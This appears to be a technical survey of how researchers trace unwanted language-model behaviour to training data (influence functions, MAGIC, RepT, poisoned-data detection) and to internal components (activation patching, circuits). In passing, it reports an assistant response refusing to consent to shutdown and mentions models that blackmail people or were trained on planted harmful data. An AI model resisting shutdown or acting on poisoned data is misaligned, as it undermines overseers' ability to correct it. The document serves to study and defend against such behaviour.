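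In one test, researchers planted 50 poisoned images among the 50,000 in an image classifier's training set. Removing a random half of the data did not change the classifier's response to the attack, so removing one image at a time would have found nothing. When they trained about 12,500 models from scratch on subsets of the data, 97% of the images the method flagged were poisoned, but it found only 54% of the poisoned images. Fine-tuning the existing classifier on each subset took less compute, and with about 18,700 such models the method found 87%.

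Lin and colleagues also searched in two steps, first for suspicious groups and then for suspicious members within them. They sorted 300,000 product reviewers into 300 groups and poisoned the reviews of 15 reviewers in two of the groups. With about 1,500 models, the two-step search found 60% of the poisoned reviewers with almost no false alarms, while the one-step version had found none.

Retraining on random subsets can reveal the influence of duplicated examples that removing one example at a time would miss, because some subsets leave out both copies. But the method still depends on a small number of examples being responsible for the behavior. That may not be true of date confusion in Gemini, which rose smoothly as the share of Gemini responses increased.

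*DataExposer* (Galhotra, Fariha and colleagues, 2021) searches for a responsible property of the data instead of responsible examples. It compares a dataset on which a system works with one on which it fails, and lists the properties that differ, such as a correlation between race and zip code. It then alters the failing dataset to remove one of these differences and checks whether the system works. It can alter several properties together to reduce the number of tests. On three real applications, the method found the cause with fewer than five alterations, while two earlier methods needed 10 to 1,000 times as many.

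Altering a property is more like swapping responses than deleting them, and "responses that involve roleplay" is a property in much the same sense. This saves work only if the right property is on the list. Galhotra and colleagues assume that domain experts can name the likely kinds of properties in advance, which is reasonable for an unfair classifier but harder to assume for a language model that blackmails people.

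## Estimating the influence of each training example

Training thousands of language models on different subsets of the data takes far too much compute, so training-data attribution (TDA) methods try to predict the results of retraining from a single trained model. A TDA method takes a query, usually a prompt and the model's unwanted response, and scores each training example by how much it contributed to that response. Most methods try to estimate leave-one-out influence, the effect of retraining without a given example.

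### Deriving the influence function

The usual shortcut treats removal as a gradual change. Each example starts with an importance of 1, and removing it lowers its importance to 0. An influence function measures how fast the model's behavior changes when the importance first moves away from 1, and assumes that this rate stays the same all the way to 0. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive it roughly as follows:

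1. Training looks for the weights $\theta^*$ that minimize $J$, the average loss over $N$ examples. At the minimum, the gradient of $J$ is zero.
2. Give one example, $z$, a little extra importance $\varepsilon$. The minimum moves to the point where $\nabla J(\theta) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \theta) = 0$, where $L$ is the loss on a single example.
3. Differentiating this equation gives the rate at which the weights move, $d\theta/d\varepsilon = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss rises when the weights move away from the minimum.
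4. Multiplying by the gradient of the behavior $f$ converts a movement of the weights into a change in behavior. Each example makes up $1/N$ of the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\varepsilon = -1/N$.

The predicted effect of removing $z$ is therefore

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

For a toy case, take a model with one weight, θ, that has to predict the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 9 with a single value. Under squared loss, $(\theta - z)^2$, the best value is the mean, which is 3. The behavior is θ itself, so its gradient is 1. The second derivative of the loss is 2, and the gradient for the 9 is $2(3 - 9) = -12$. The formula gives

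$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-12) = -1.5$$

But without the 9 the mean is 1, so the true change is −2. The formula underestimates the change because the rate of change isn't constant. If the 9 has importance $w$, the mean is $(3 + 9w)/(3 + w)$, and its slope is $24/(3 + w)^2$. The slope is 1.5 when $w = 1$ and rises to 2.67 as $w$ falls to 0.

For a mean of $N$ numbers, the formula predicts $(N-1)/N$ of the true change from removing one of them. With 25,000 numbers the error would be negligible. Groups are a bigger problem, because the formula adds up the predictions for their members. It predicts that removing a single 1 raises the mean by 0.5, so it predicts a rise of 1.5 from removing all three 1s, but the mean actually rises by 6, from 3 to 9.

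Exact leave-one-out tests would also miss most of this, since removing a single 1 raises the mean by two-thirds, and three times that is only 2. The problem can be worse in neural networks. Once a model predicts a repeated example almost perfectly, the gradient of the loss on that example is close to zero, so each copy and the group as a whole get scores near zero. An influence function could therefore miss both copies of the dangerous-dose example.

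Neural networks also violate the assumptions behind the derivation. They have many equally good minima, and developers normally stop training before reaching one, so the Hessian may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues replace it with an approximation that has no negative curvature and add a small constant to make it invertible. The formula now estimates how the finished model would shift if one example counted slightly more in training, while the model's weights and other predictions stayed close to where they are. Grosse and colleagues expect this to miss large reorganizations during training, and they checked their estimates against this local adjustment, not against retraining.

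### Checking an estimate

The most direct way to check a training data attribution (TDA) method is to retrain the model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) do this in *MAGIC* using the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). They remove a random 1% of the training data, retrain, measure the loss on a query, and repeat this for many random subsets. The LDS is the rank correlation between the losses the TDA method predicted and the actual losses. A score of 1 means the method ranked the losses correctly, and a score of 0 is no better than guessing.

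A high LDS is good evidence, but it is measured by removing a random 1% of the examples, while an investigator wants to remove those with the highest scores. A straight-line prediction is less reliable for a removal that changes the model more. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the predicted effect. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of two established methods before plotting them, because the predictions were off by orders of magnitude.

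A check that takes less compute is to plant bad examples in the training data and see whether the method ranks them at the top. Researchers often report precision, such as the share of the top 100 examples that they planted, or the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). AUPRC is 1 if every planted example ranks above all the others, and a random ranking gives an AUPRC about equal to the planted share of the data. But if the planted examples look like the query, a method can find them by resemblance alone, without estimating any causal effect.

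### Methods based on gradients

The best-known estimators all compare the gradient of a training example with the gradient of the query, but they make different approximations:

| Method | Main approximation | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | A simplified Hessian, with each layer treated separately | Two matrices and a set of scaling values per layer |
| TracIn | Ignores how later training changes an example's effect | Checkpoints from the training run |
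| TRAK | Treats the network as a linear model | Compressed gradients from several checkpoints |
| MAGIC | Assumes a constant rate of change, but calculates that rate exactly | A few checkpoints, from which it can replay the run |

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues scaled up to a model of that size, approximates each layer's part of the Hessian using two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, EK-FAC takes about three times as much memory as the layer's weights. Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the part of the network that processes each token separately.

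Even with this shortcut, the method requires a gradient for every training sequence, and computing these for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients and kept them all in memory so that they could reuse each training gradient for many queries, but they could still search only a fraction of the corpus. One query was a response in which an assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence they found was a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay. Influence was spread over many sequences, which suggests that deleting this scene would have little effect on the response.

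TracIn estimates influence without the Hessian. At each checkpoint, it multiplies the gradient of the training example by the gradient of the query and by the learning rate, then adds up the results. A positive total means that training on the example made the response more likely. TracIn doesn't account for later training, which may strengthen or undo this effect.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a fuller method that follows an example's effect through the later updates. They found that the largest avoidable error came from assuming plain gradient descent, as existing methods did. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales each weight's update according to its past gradients. To measure an example's true effect, the researchers left it out of one update and replayed the rest of the run. Accounting for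 AdamW raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2 1B, at the lowest learning rate tested for each. At a learning rate 12 times higher, the corrected method reached only 0.28 on Llama. The estimates also got worse over longer runs, because the error from each step accumulates.

TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks it to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. Once it has stored these smaller gradients, each extra query takes little compute.

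### Differentiating through the whole training run

MAGIC calculates the rate of change exactly. It starts from the query's loss on the finished model and works backward through every update, using the chain rule to find how the loss depends on the importance of each example. This requires the model's state at every step, and storing them all would take an enormous amount of space, so the underlying algorithm saves only a few checkpoints and reruns the steps between them as needed (*GUILD*, 2026). *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one such calculation is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data.

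Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC achieved an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier when they removed 1% of its training data, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, as expected from a linear prediction.

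The calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and each new query requires repeating it. An investigator can save compute by treating the average loss over many bad responses as a single query, but then learns only which examples matter for the average.

Ilyas and Engstrom made training fully deterministic, using the same starting weights and order of examples in every run. MAGIC therefore predicts how one particular model would have turned out, not what a new run would produce. It also needs training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which standard training often does not. Ilyas and Engstrom work around this by training for a few hundred steps before starting the analysis, which leaves out the earliest data.

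It is doubtful whether this accuracy holds over a long run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to an 86-million-parameter model that they trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic for 30,518 steps. MAGIC works backward through the run, and the derivative it computed grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even 0.4% growth compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$ over the run, but the usual 32-bit number format can only hold values up to about $10^{38}$. As a result, 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the growth gave finite scores, but their LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. These figures are imprecise because Lee and colleagues tested only 12 removals per run, but a method as accurate as MAGIC was on Gemma would have scored far higher.

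The method worked well over short stretches of training. On a 152-million-parameter model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 for four stretches of 100 steps each. Multiplying gradients at a single checkpoint, the simplest relative of TracIn, scored near zero on the same tests. Fine-tuning runs are often short, so MAGIC may work better for planted fine-tuning data than for pretraining data.

The rankings of individual pieces of text also depended on the training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the correlation between the old and new rankings was at most 0.09. The influence of broader kinds of data was more consistent. Arithmetic problems with worked solutions were overrepresented among the most influential pieces in every run. When the researchers deleted all of these problems, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with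 148 after a random deletion of the same size. (The test problems used the same format as the worked solutions, which probably exaggerates the importance of the deleted data.) For a developer who plans to retrain from a new seed, a finding about a kind of data is therefore more reliable than a list of influential examples.

### Comparing internal representations

Other methods work with the model's activations (its internal representations). The simplest, Rep-Sim, ranks training examples by how similar their activations are to the query's. It assumes that the model learned the response from the examples it represents similarly to the query, and it doesn't estimate the effect of removing an example.

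*Representation gradient tracing* (RepT), from *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), adds information about the response. It describes each example with two vectors from one layer. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarizes the prompt. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response, which indicates how the representation would have to change to make that response more likely. RepT joins the two vectors and ranks training examples by how closely the direction of their combined vector matches that of the query's.

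To test RepT, Li and colleagues mixed 250 harmful examples into 4,750 ordinary ones and fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Of the 100 examples RepT ranked highest, 98% to 100% were harmful. The figure was 43% to 56% for LESS, which compares the directions of compressed gradients, and 6% to 23% for an influence function. RepT took 26 minutes on a Llama 2 model with all 7 billion weights fine-tuned, compared with 140 hours for LESS. It stored 14 kilobytes per example, while an uncompressed gradient would take 25 gigabytes.

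These results are striking, but a method could do well on this test just by finding examples that resemble the query. The queries were harmful requests with harmful answers, as were the planted examples, while the ordinary examples were mostly about something else. None of the six rival methods was a simple text search or a classifier. Li and colleagues showed that RepT finds planted data, but they didn't remove its top examples and retrain, so they didn't show that its scores predict the effect of removing those examples.

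### Searching and reading the training text

An investigator can also ignore the network and search the training data for the words of the response. The TRACEALIGN system, which Das, Jain and Chadha (2025), in *TRACE*, present, does this with a suffix array. This is an index of every position in a collection of unsafe documents, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Because of the sorting, the system can find every exact copy of a phrase quickly, much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It discards phrases that occur more than three times, on the grounds that these are usually boilerplate, and scores the rest by how rare their tokens are:

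$$\text{BCI}(s) = -\sum_j \log P_{\text{train}}(t_j)$$

Here $P_{\text{train}}(t_j)$ is the share of the training corpus made up by token $t_j$. Das and colleagues call the score the Belief Conflict Index, but the formula measures only how long a phrase is and how rare its tokens are. Three tokens that each make up a thousandth of the corpus score 20.7, which is above the threshold of 20 at which the system refuses to answer. A harmless phrase could therefore trigger a refusal just by appearing in an unsafe document.

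Unlike a gradient, an exact match proves that a text was in the training data, but it doesn't prove that the model would have answered differently without that text. The search also misses paraphrases, and its limit of three copies excludes widely repeated text, which may be the cause if the influence is spread across many documents.

A judge model can also read every example and flag those that seem likely to teach the behavior. This takes modest compute per example, and the judge can explain its choices. However, it can find only what it is instructed to look for, and its verdict is the same whichever model trained on the data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) compared the two approaches on data that causes emergent misalignment. Filtering by estimated influence changed the misalignment rate more effectively than filtering by a rubric for qualities such as how wrong and how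 assertive the advice was. The most influential examples also differed between models, which a judge that sees only the text could not have predicted.

Classifiers and gradient methods can work together. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for fewer than 100 unsafe examples among more than 40,000. Using the model's own long harmful responses as queries worked poorly, because most of the tokens were innocuous and diluted the signal. They therefore had a classifier flag fewer than 200 candidates, checked these by hand, and used the confirmed ones as queries for a gradient method. This achieved an AUPRC up to 7.5% higher than the best classifier's.

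### How the methods compare

Researchers tend to test their own methods on their own data, so *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan et al., 2025) introduces a common benchmark with three tasks: selecting training data that improves a model, finding unsafe examples hidden in the training data, and finding the examples that taught a model a particular fact. The paper tests EK-FAC, LESS, two simple gradient comparisons and two other attribution methods, along with baselines such as Rep-Sim, classifiers and BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query.

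For the second task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a harder version, they added examples in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. These look like the unsafe examples but teach the opposite. The table gives AUPRC for this task and, for the facts, the share of the relevant examples that appeared in the top 50. The attribution methods and Rep-Sim used Llama 3.2 1B, while WildGuard and Llama Guard are classifiers that read each example:

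| Method | Unsafe data | Unsafe data, with refusals added | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.55 | 0.30 | 47% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.69 | 0.51 | 58% |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.48 | 57% |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 | 49% |
| Rep-Sim | 0.76 | 0.60 | 55% |
| BM25 | – | – | 24% |
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 | – |
| Llama Guard | 0.78 | 0.77 | – |

No method was best on every task. The classifiers were best at finding unsafe data, and adding refusals barely affected their performance. But their developers had trained them to recognize unsafe content, so they would be of little use for finding the source of an unexpected habit such as mentioning goblins. For tracing facts, gradient cosine similarity did best with this model, but on the larger Llama 3.1 8B it tied with Rep-Sim at 63%.

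The added refusals also cast doubt on the near-perfect results for RepT. They lowered Rep-Sim's score on Llama 3.1 8B from 0.99 to 0.59. RepT may be less affected, since it takes the start of the response into account, but Li and colleagues didn't add refusals to their training data.

In the data-selection task, the simple methods matched or beat those that used more computation. When Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on data selected for a multi-subject exam, random selection scored 60.2%. Gradient cosine similarity scored only 58.4%, despite using 11 times as much computation, and a weighted version of Rep-Sim did best, at 62.4%.

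If several methods did about equally well because they flagged the same examples, an investigator could use whichever needs the least compute. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested this in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* by comparing 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models (which represent a text's meaning as numbers) or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and had every method rank 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset.

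Methods that used the same kind of information tended to agree, at least on which of two documents mattered more. Methods that used different kinds agreed little, and the rankings from gradients and from text embeddings were almost uncorrelated. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. This test is lenient, because a method that ranked documents in exactly the reverse order would also get a perfect score.

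The study had no retraining results to compare with, so it doesn't show which methods were right. Its results do show that filtering a large dataset with a word search before running a gradient method is risky, because the search may discard the examples that the gradient method would have ranked highest.

### What distorts the scores

Word overlap affects influence estimates as well as text search. For the shutdown query, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 20 sequences for an 810-million-parameter model all shared short strings with the response, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. The larger model's top sequences had much less overlap. *Concept Influence* (2026) also found that standard influence functions favor examples with similar syntax.

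Overlap can be evidence of influence, since a model may learn a phrase from text that contains it, but this is hard to tell apart from coincidence. Jiao and colleagues separated the two by replacing names in the training examples, for instance writing "Google" where the true answer was "Microsoft". The model then learned the false fact, and a search for the words of the true one could no longer find the examples the model had learned from. In earlier tests without this change, BM25 and Rep-Sim had often outperformed the attribution methods.

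The size of an example's gradient can also distort its score. A dot product grows with the size of both gradients, so an example with a very large gradient gets an extreme score, positive or negative, for many unrelated queries. Li and colleagues found that short responses tend to have larger gradients because the loss averages over fewer tokens. Text that the model predicts badly, such as garbled text, can also have a large gradient.

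Cosine similarity removes this effect by comparing only the directions of the gradients, and it beat the dot product on both versions of the unsafe-data task. However, it also discards the size of the gradients, which can be informative. In the toy case, the gradient for the 9 is three times as large as the gradient for each 1, and removing the 9 moves the mean three times as far as removing a 1. One check is to score the same examples against an unrelated, harmless response. Examples that rank near the top for both queries probably rank there because their gradients are large, not because they are connected to the misbehavior.

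## Locating causes inside the model by changing activations

Researchers use training-data attribution to look for the examples that taught a model a behavior. They can also look for the part of the trained network that produces the behavior by changing activations while the model processes a prompt. This intervention can show that the output depends on the part they changed, which a suspiciousness ranking of neurons cannot do. Changing activations requires no training, so they can run thousands of tests.

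### Causal tracing

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer every token has its own list of activations. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's list, a running total called the residual stream, which all later layers read.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where in this grid of tokens and layers a model recalls a fact. They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". They ran it in three ways:

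1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but replace the activations at one token and one layer with those from the clean run.

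They repeat the third run for every token and layer to see which activations bring the right answer back. The total effect is the damage done by the noise, and the indirect effect is the part of it that one restoration repairs:

$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}} \qquad \text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The probability of the right answer, P, averaged 27.0% over 1,000 facts in the clean run and 8.4% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised P to 17.1%. This indirect effect of 8.7 points was 47% of the total effect.

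Restoring activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because those activations produce the model's answer. The effect in the middle layers was a new finding. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs in those layers, the indirect effect reached 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that these MLPs recall facts about the subject.

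### Patching between two prompts

Causal tracing is an early form of activation patching. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another. The two runs can use different prompts, so researchers don't need to add noise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends prompts that differ in a single respect. "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in" differ only in the landmark, so patching between them locates the components that process the landmark. Patching between English and Italian versions of the same prompt locates the components that represent the language.

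Patching can't detect a component that behaves the same way in both runs. If an investigator compares a harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one, patching may reveal where the model registers the harm, but not the effect of a system prompt that both runs share.

Several recent studies apply patching to unwanted behavior. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses a trigger phrase that makes a model switch from English to French. The researchers add noise to the trigger and restore one component at a time, much as Meng and colleagues did with landmarks. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) patches in both directions between a false and a correct answer to the same prompt. It also uses controls to check whether any change to the activations would have the same effect, since a disturbed model may drop a behavior simply because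 it no longer works properly.

### Restoring and removing

There are two directions in which to patch. Restoring copies an activation from a run with the behavior into a run without it, and so tests whether the activation is sufficient to bring the behavior back. Removing copies in the opposite direction and tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a simple example that the two tests can give opposite results. Suppose that components A and B feed a third component, C, which produces the behavior:

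| What C needs | Restoring only A or only B | Removing only A or only B |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Behavior stays absent | Behavior disappears |
| Either A or B | Behavior returns | Behavior continues |

If C needs both A and B, restoring only one makes it look irrelevant. If either A or B is enough for C, removing only one makes it look irrelevant, just as a training example looks irrelevant if you delete it but keep its duplicate. An investigator who only restores or only removes activations can therefore miss most of a mechanism.

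Restoring an activation may also identify a late step and miss the earlier steps it depends on. In a second example, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", because that output already reflects the information the head copied.

### The choice of corruption and measurement

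Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the search for where facts are located in GPT-2 XL, using two ways to corrupt the subject of the prompt. When they added noise to the subject, the effect of restoring MLP activations peaked clearly around layer 16. The peak was barely visible when they instead replaced the subject with a similar one, such as another landmark. Noise made the peak two to five times higher than replacement did, depending on how many layers they restored at once.

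Noise may put the network into states it never encountered in training, which would disrupt more than the model's knowledge of the subject. There is some evidence for this from GPT-2 Small, tested on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Some attention heads copy the right name into the answer, and on normal prompts these heads give that name an average of 58% of their attention. With noise, the heads divided their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Swapping the names instead of adding noise preserved the normal pattern.

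Meng and colleagues had found that their results held across different noise settings, but they compared kinds of noise with each other without testing noise against swapping. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did. They recommend swapping where possible.

The original experiment also restored several neighboring MLPs at once. When Zhang and Nanda restored five at a time, the peak effect was 1.75 times the sum of the five separate effects. The layers may produce an effect together that none produces alone, so the peak measures the effect of a group and can make the mechanism look more concentrated than it is.

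The choice of measurement also affects which components researchers detect. GPT-2 Small has two attention heads that push against the right name. After corruption, the right name's probability averaged only 3%, so restoring one of these heads could lower it by at most 3 percentage points on average, and the researchers' threshold missed one of them. They detected both by measuring the difference between the two names' logits, which are the scores a model gives tokens before converting them to probabilities. A logit can keep falling when the probability is already near zero. Measuring probability could also make it hard to detect a component that suppresses a rare harmful answer, because that answer's probability is already so low.

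### Later components can compensate

Removing a component also changes what later components do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the right answer, and some later MLPs that normally lower that answer's logit lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes offset about 70% of the lost contribution to the logit.

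If a layer adds 10 to the answer's logit, removing it may lower the logit by only 3. Heimersheim and Nanda reply that this remaining 30% of the effect is usually still large enough to notice. That is fair for an important component, but the effect of removing a minor one could easily be too small to distinguish from random variation.

Layers also compensate for each other in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in much of the network partly reversed what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. The cosine similarity between the two additions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

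Some of the apparent self-repair after a removal may therefore be normal operation, because when a layer adds less, the next layer has less to undo. Explaining a behavior by what a single layer writes is also risky, since the next layer may erase part of it. Much of the research on patching has used GPT-2, one of the two families without the pattern, so the results may make mechanisms in newer models look simpler than they are.

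### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. GPT-2 Small has only 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, but according to *MechRL* (2026) there are roughly 32,000 connections between components to test. Larger models have far more, and there may be millions of sparse autoencoder latents.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect and the estimate as

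$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a) \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

Here $a$ is a component's activation in the destination run, $\delta$ is the change that patching would make to it, and $M$ measures the output, for example as the log-probability of the correct token. The estimate multiplies $\delta$ by the rate at which $M$ changes with $a$. Like an influence function, it assumes that this rate stays constant.

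The estimate can be very wrong when the rate varies. Suppose the output is $1/(1 + e^{-a})$, an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends, and patching would change $a$ from −4 to 4. The output would rise from 0.02 to 0.98, a true effect of 0.96. But the slope at −4 is only 0.018, so attribution patching would estimate the effect as 0.018 × 8 = 0.14 and make an important component look unimportant.

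Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with exact patching for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the smallest and largest true effects. Most of the error came from how later layers respond to a patch, so knowing the curve of the patched component itself helped little.

They reduced the error by adding a second-order term, which accounts for how the slope changes:

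$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. In the example with the S-shaped curve, this raises the estimate from 0.14 to 0.69. For large changes, the researchers divide the patch into smaller steps and correct each one. These are some of their results:

| Model | Task | Error without correction | One step | Five steps |
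|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Names | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Names | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Pythia-410M | Names | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Facts | 61% | 57% | 57% |

The correction works very well on some tasks and hardly at all on others. For Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error. On the fact tasks, the error was still between 32% and 64% with five steps, so the shortcut estimates effect sizes poorly on those tasks.

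Errors in estimated effect size matter less if the ranking is roughly right, but they can also drop a component from the list of candidates. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction raised it only to 12th. It makes sense to use attribution patching to select a generous number of candidates, then patch those exactly.

### Circuits and attribution graphs

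A ranking of components doesn't show how they work together. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behavior. Researchers can find the connections with path patching, which changes what one component passes to another without changing what it passes to anything else.

Zhang and Wang note that recent large-scale work, including the circuit tracing that Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, applies attribution to learned features instead of heads or neurons. This produces an attribution graph. Its nodes include the features active on a prompt, and its arrows show the estimated contribution of each feature to later features and to the output. An investigator might follow the arrows back from a harmful word to the features that led to it.

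The features usually come from a transcoder, a simpler network that imitates the model's MLPs using interpretable parts. The imitation is imperfect, so the features miss some of the model's computation, which appears in the graph only as unexplained error. A path through the graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers need to test it by changing that model's activations.

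They can measure how much of a behavior a circuit accounts for by leaving the circuit alone and patching everything outside it. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) defines the circuit's faithfulness as

$$S = \frac{G_{\text{circuit}} - G_{\text{counterfactual}}}{G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

G is performance on the task. The counterfactual is a second input on which the model doesn't show the behavior, and it also supplies the activations outside the circuit. With the average probabilities Meng and colleagues measured, a circuit that produced the right answer with 23.3% probability would have a faithfulness of (23.3 − 8.4)/(27.0 − 8.4), or 0.80.

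High faithfulness shows that a circuit is sufficient on the prompts tested, but not that it is necessary, because another circuit may do the same job. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore asks that patching restore the behavior, that removing the circuit destroy it, that a simpler replacement preserve it, and that all of this hold on new examples. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the final test should use varied prompts. For example, a circuit found with one kind of blackmail scenario may have little to do with blackmail in another.

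### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

Replacing all of a component's activations changes everything it represents. Researchers can make a narrower change by patching a single direction, which is a particular combination of activations, and leaving the rest alone. They often use an algorithm to search for a direction that has the desired effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a search can find a direction that has this effect even though the model doesn't normally use it.

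They illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units and copies its input, x, to its output. The activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is the third unit plus twice the second. Only the third unit passes x to the output. The first has no connection to the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the source run has an input of 5 and the destination run an input of 1, so their activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). A researcher patches the direction that gives equal weight to the first two units. Their sum is 5 in the source and 1 in the destination, so the patch adds 2 to each unit in the destination, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third unit. The patch produces this output by using a difference in the first unit, which is disconnected, to activate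 the second, which is normally dormant.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small on the sentences with two names. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction in one MLP layer that would make the model prefer the wrong name. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, but patching the entire layer slightly increased it. Earlier research had also found no significant role for that layer. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

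That last test is useful because a direction the model really uses should still work without its disconnected part. One direction the researchers found in the residual stream passed the test. It reduced the preference by 141%, enough to reverse it on average, and still reduced it by 128% without the disconnected part.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that patching one would stop them from canceling. They consider this unlikely because they expect to find such directions in almost every MLP layer between two components that share a feature. Neighboring layers have been found to partly cancel each other, which makes cancellation in general seem less strange but doesn't show that it happens within a single layer. Under either interpretation, the patch changes the output by a route that doesn't explain the model's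 original answer.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to change it. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to help choose which MLP layer to edit in ROME, their method for replacing one fact with another by changing that layer's weights. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact at several layers.

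The tracing results did not predict where edits would work. At layer 6, the default for ROME on this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

One reason is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing still explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation.

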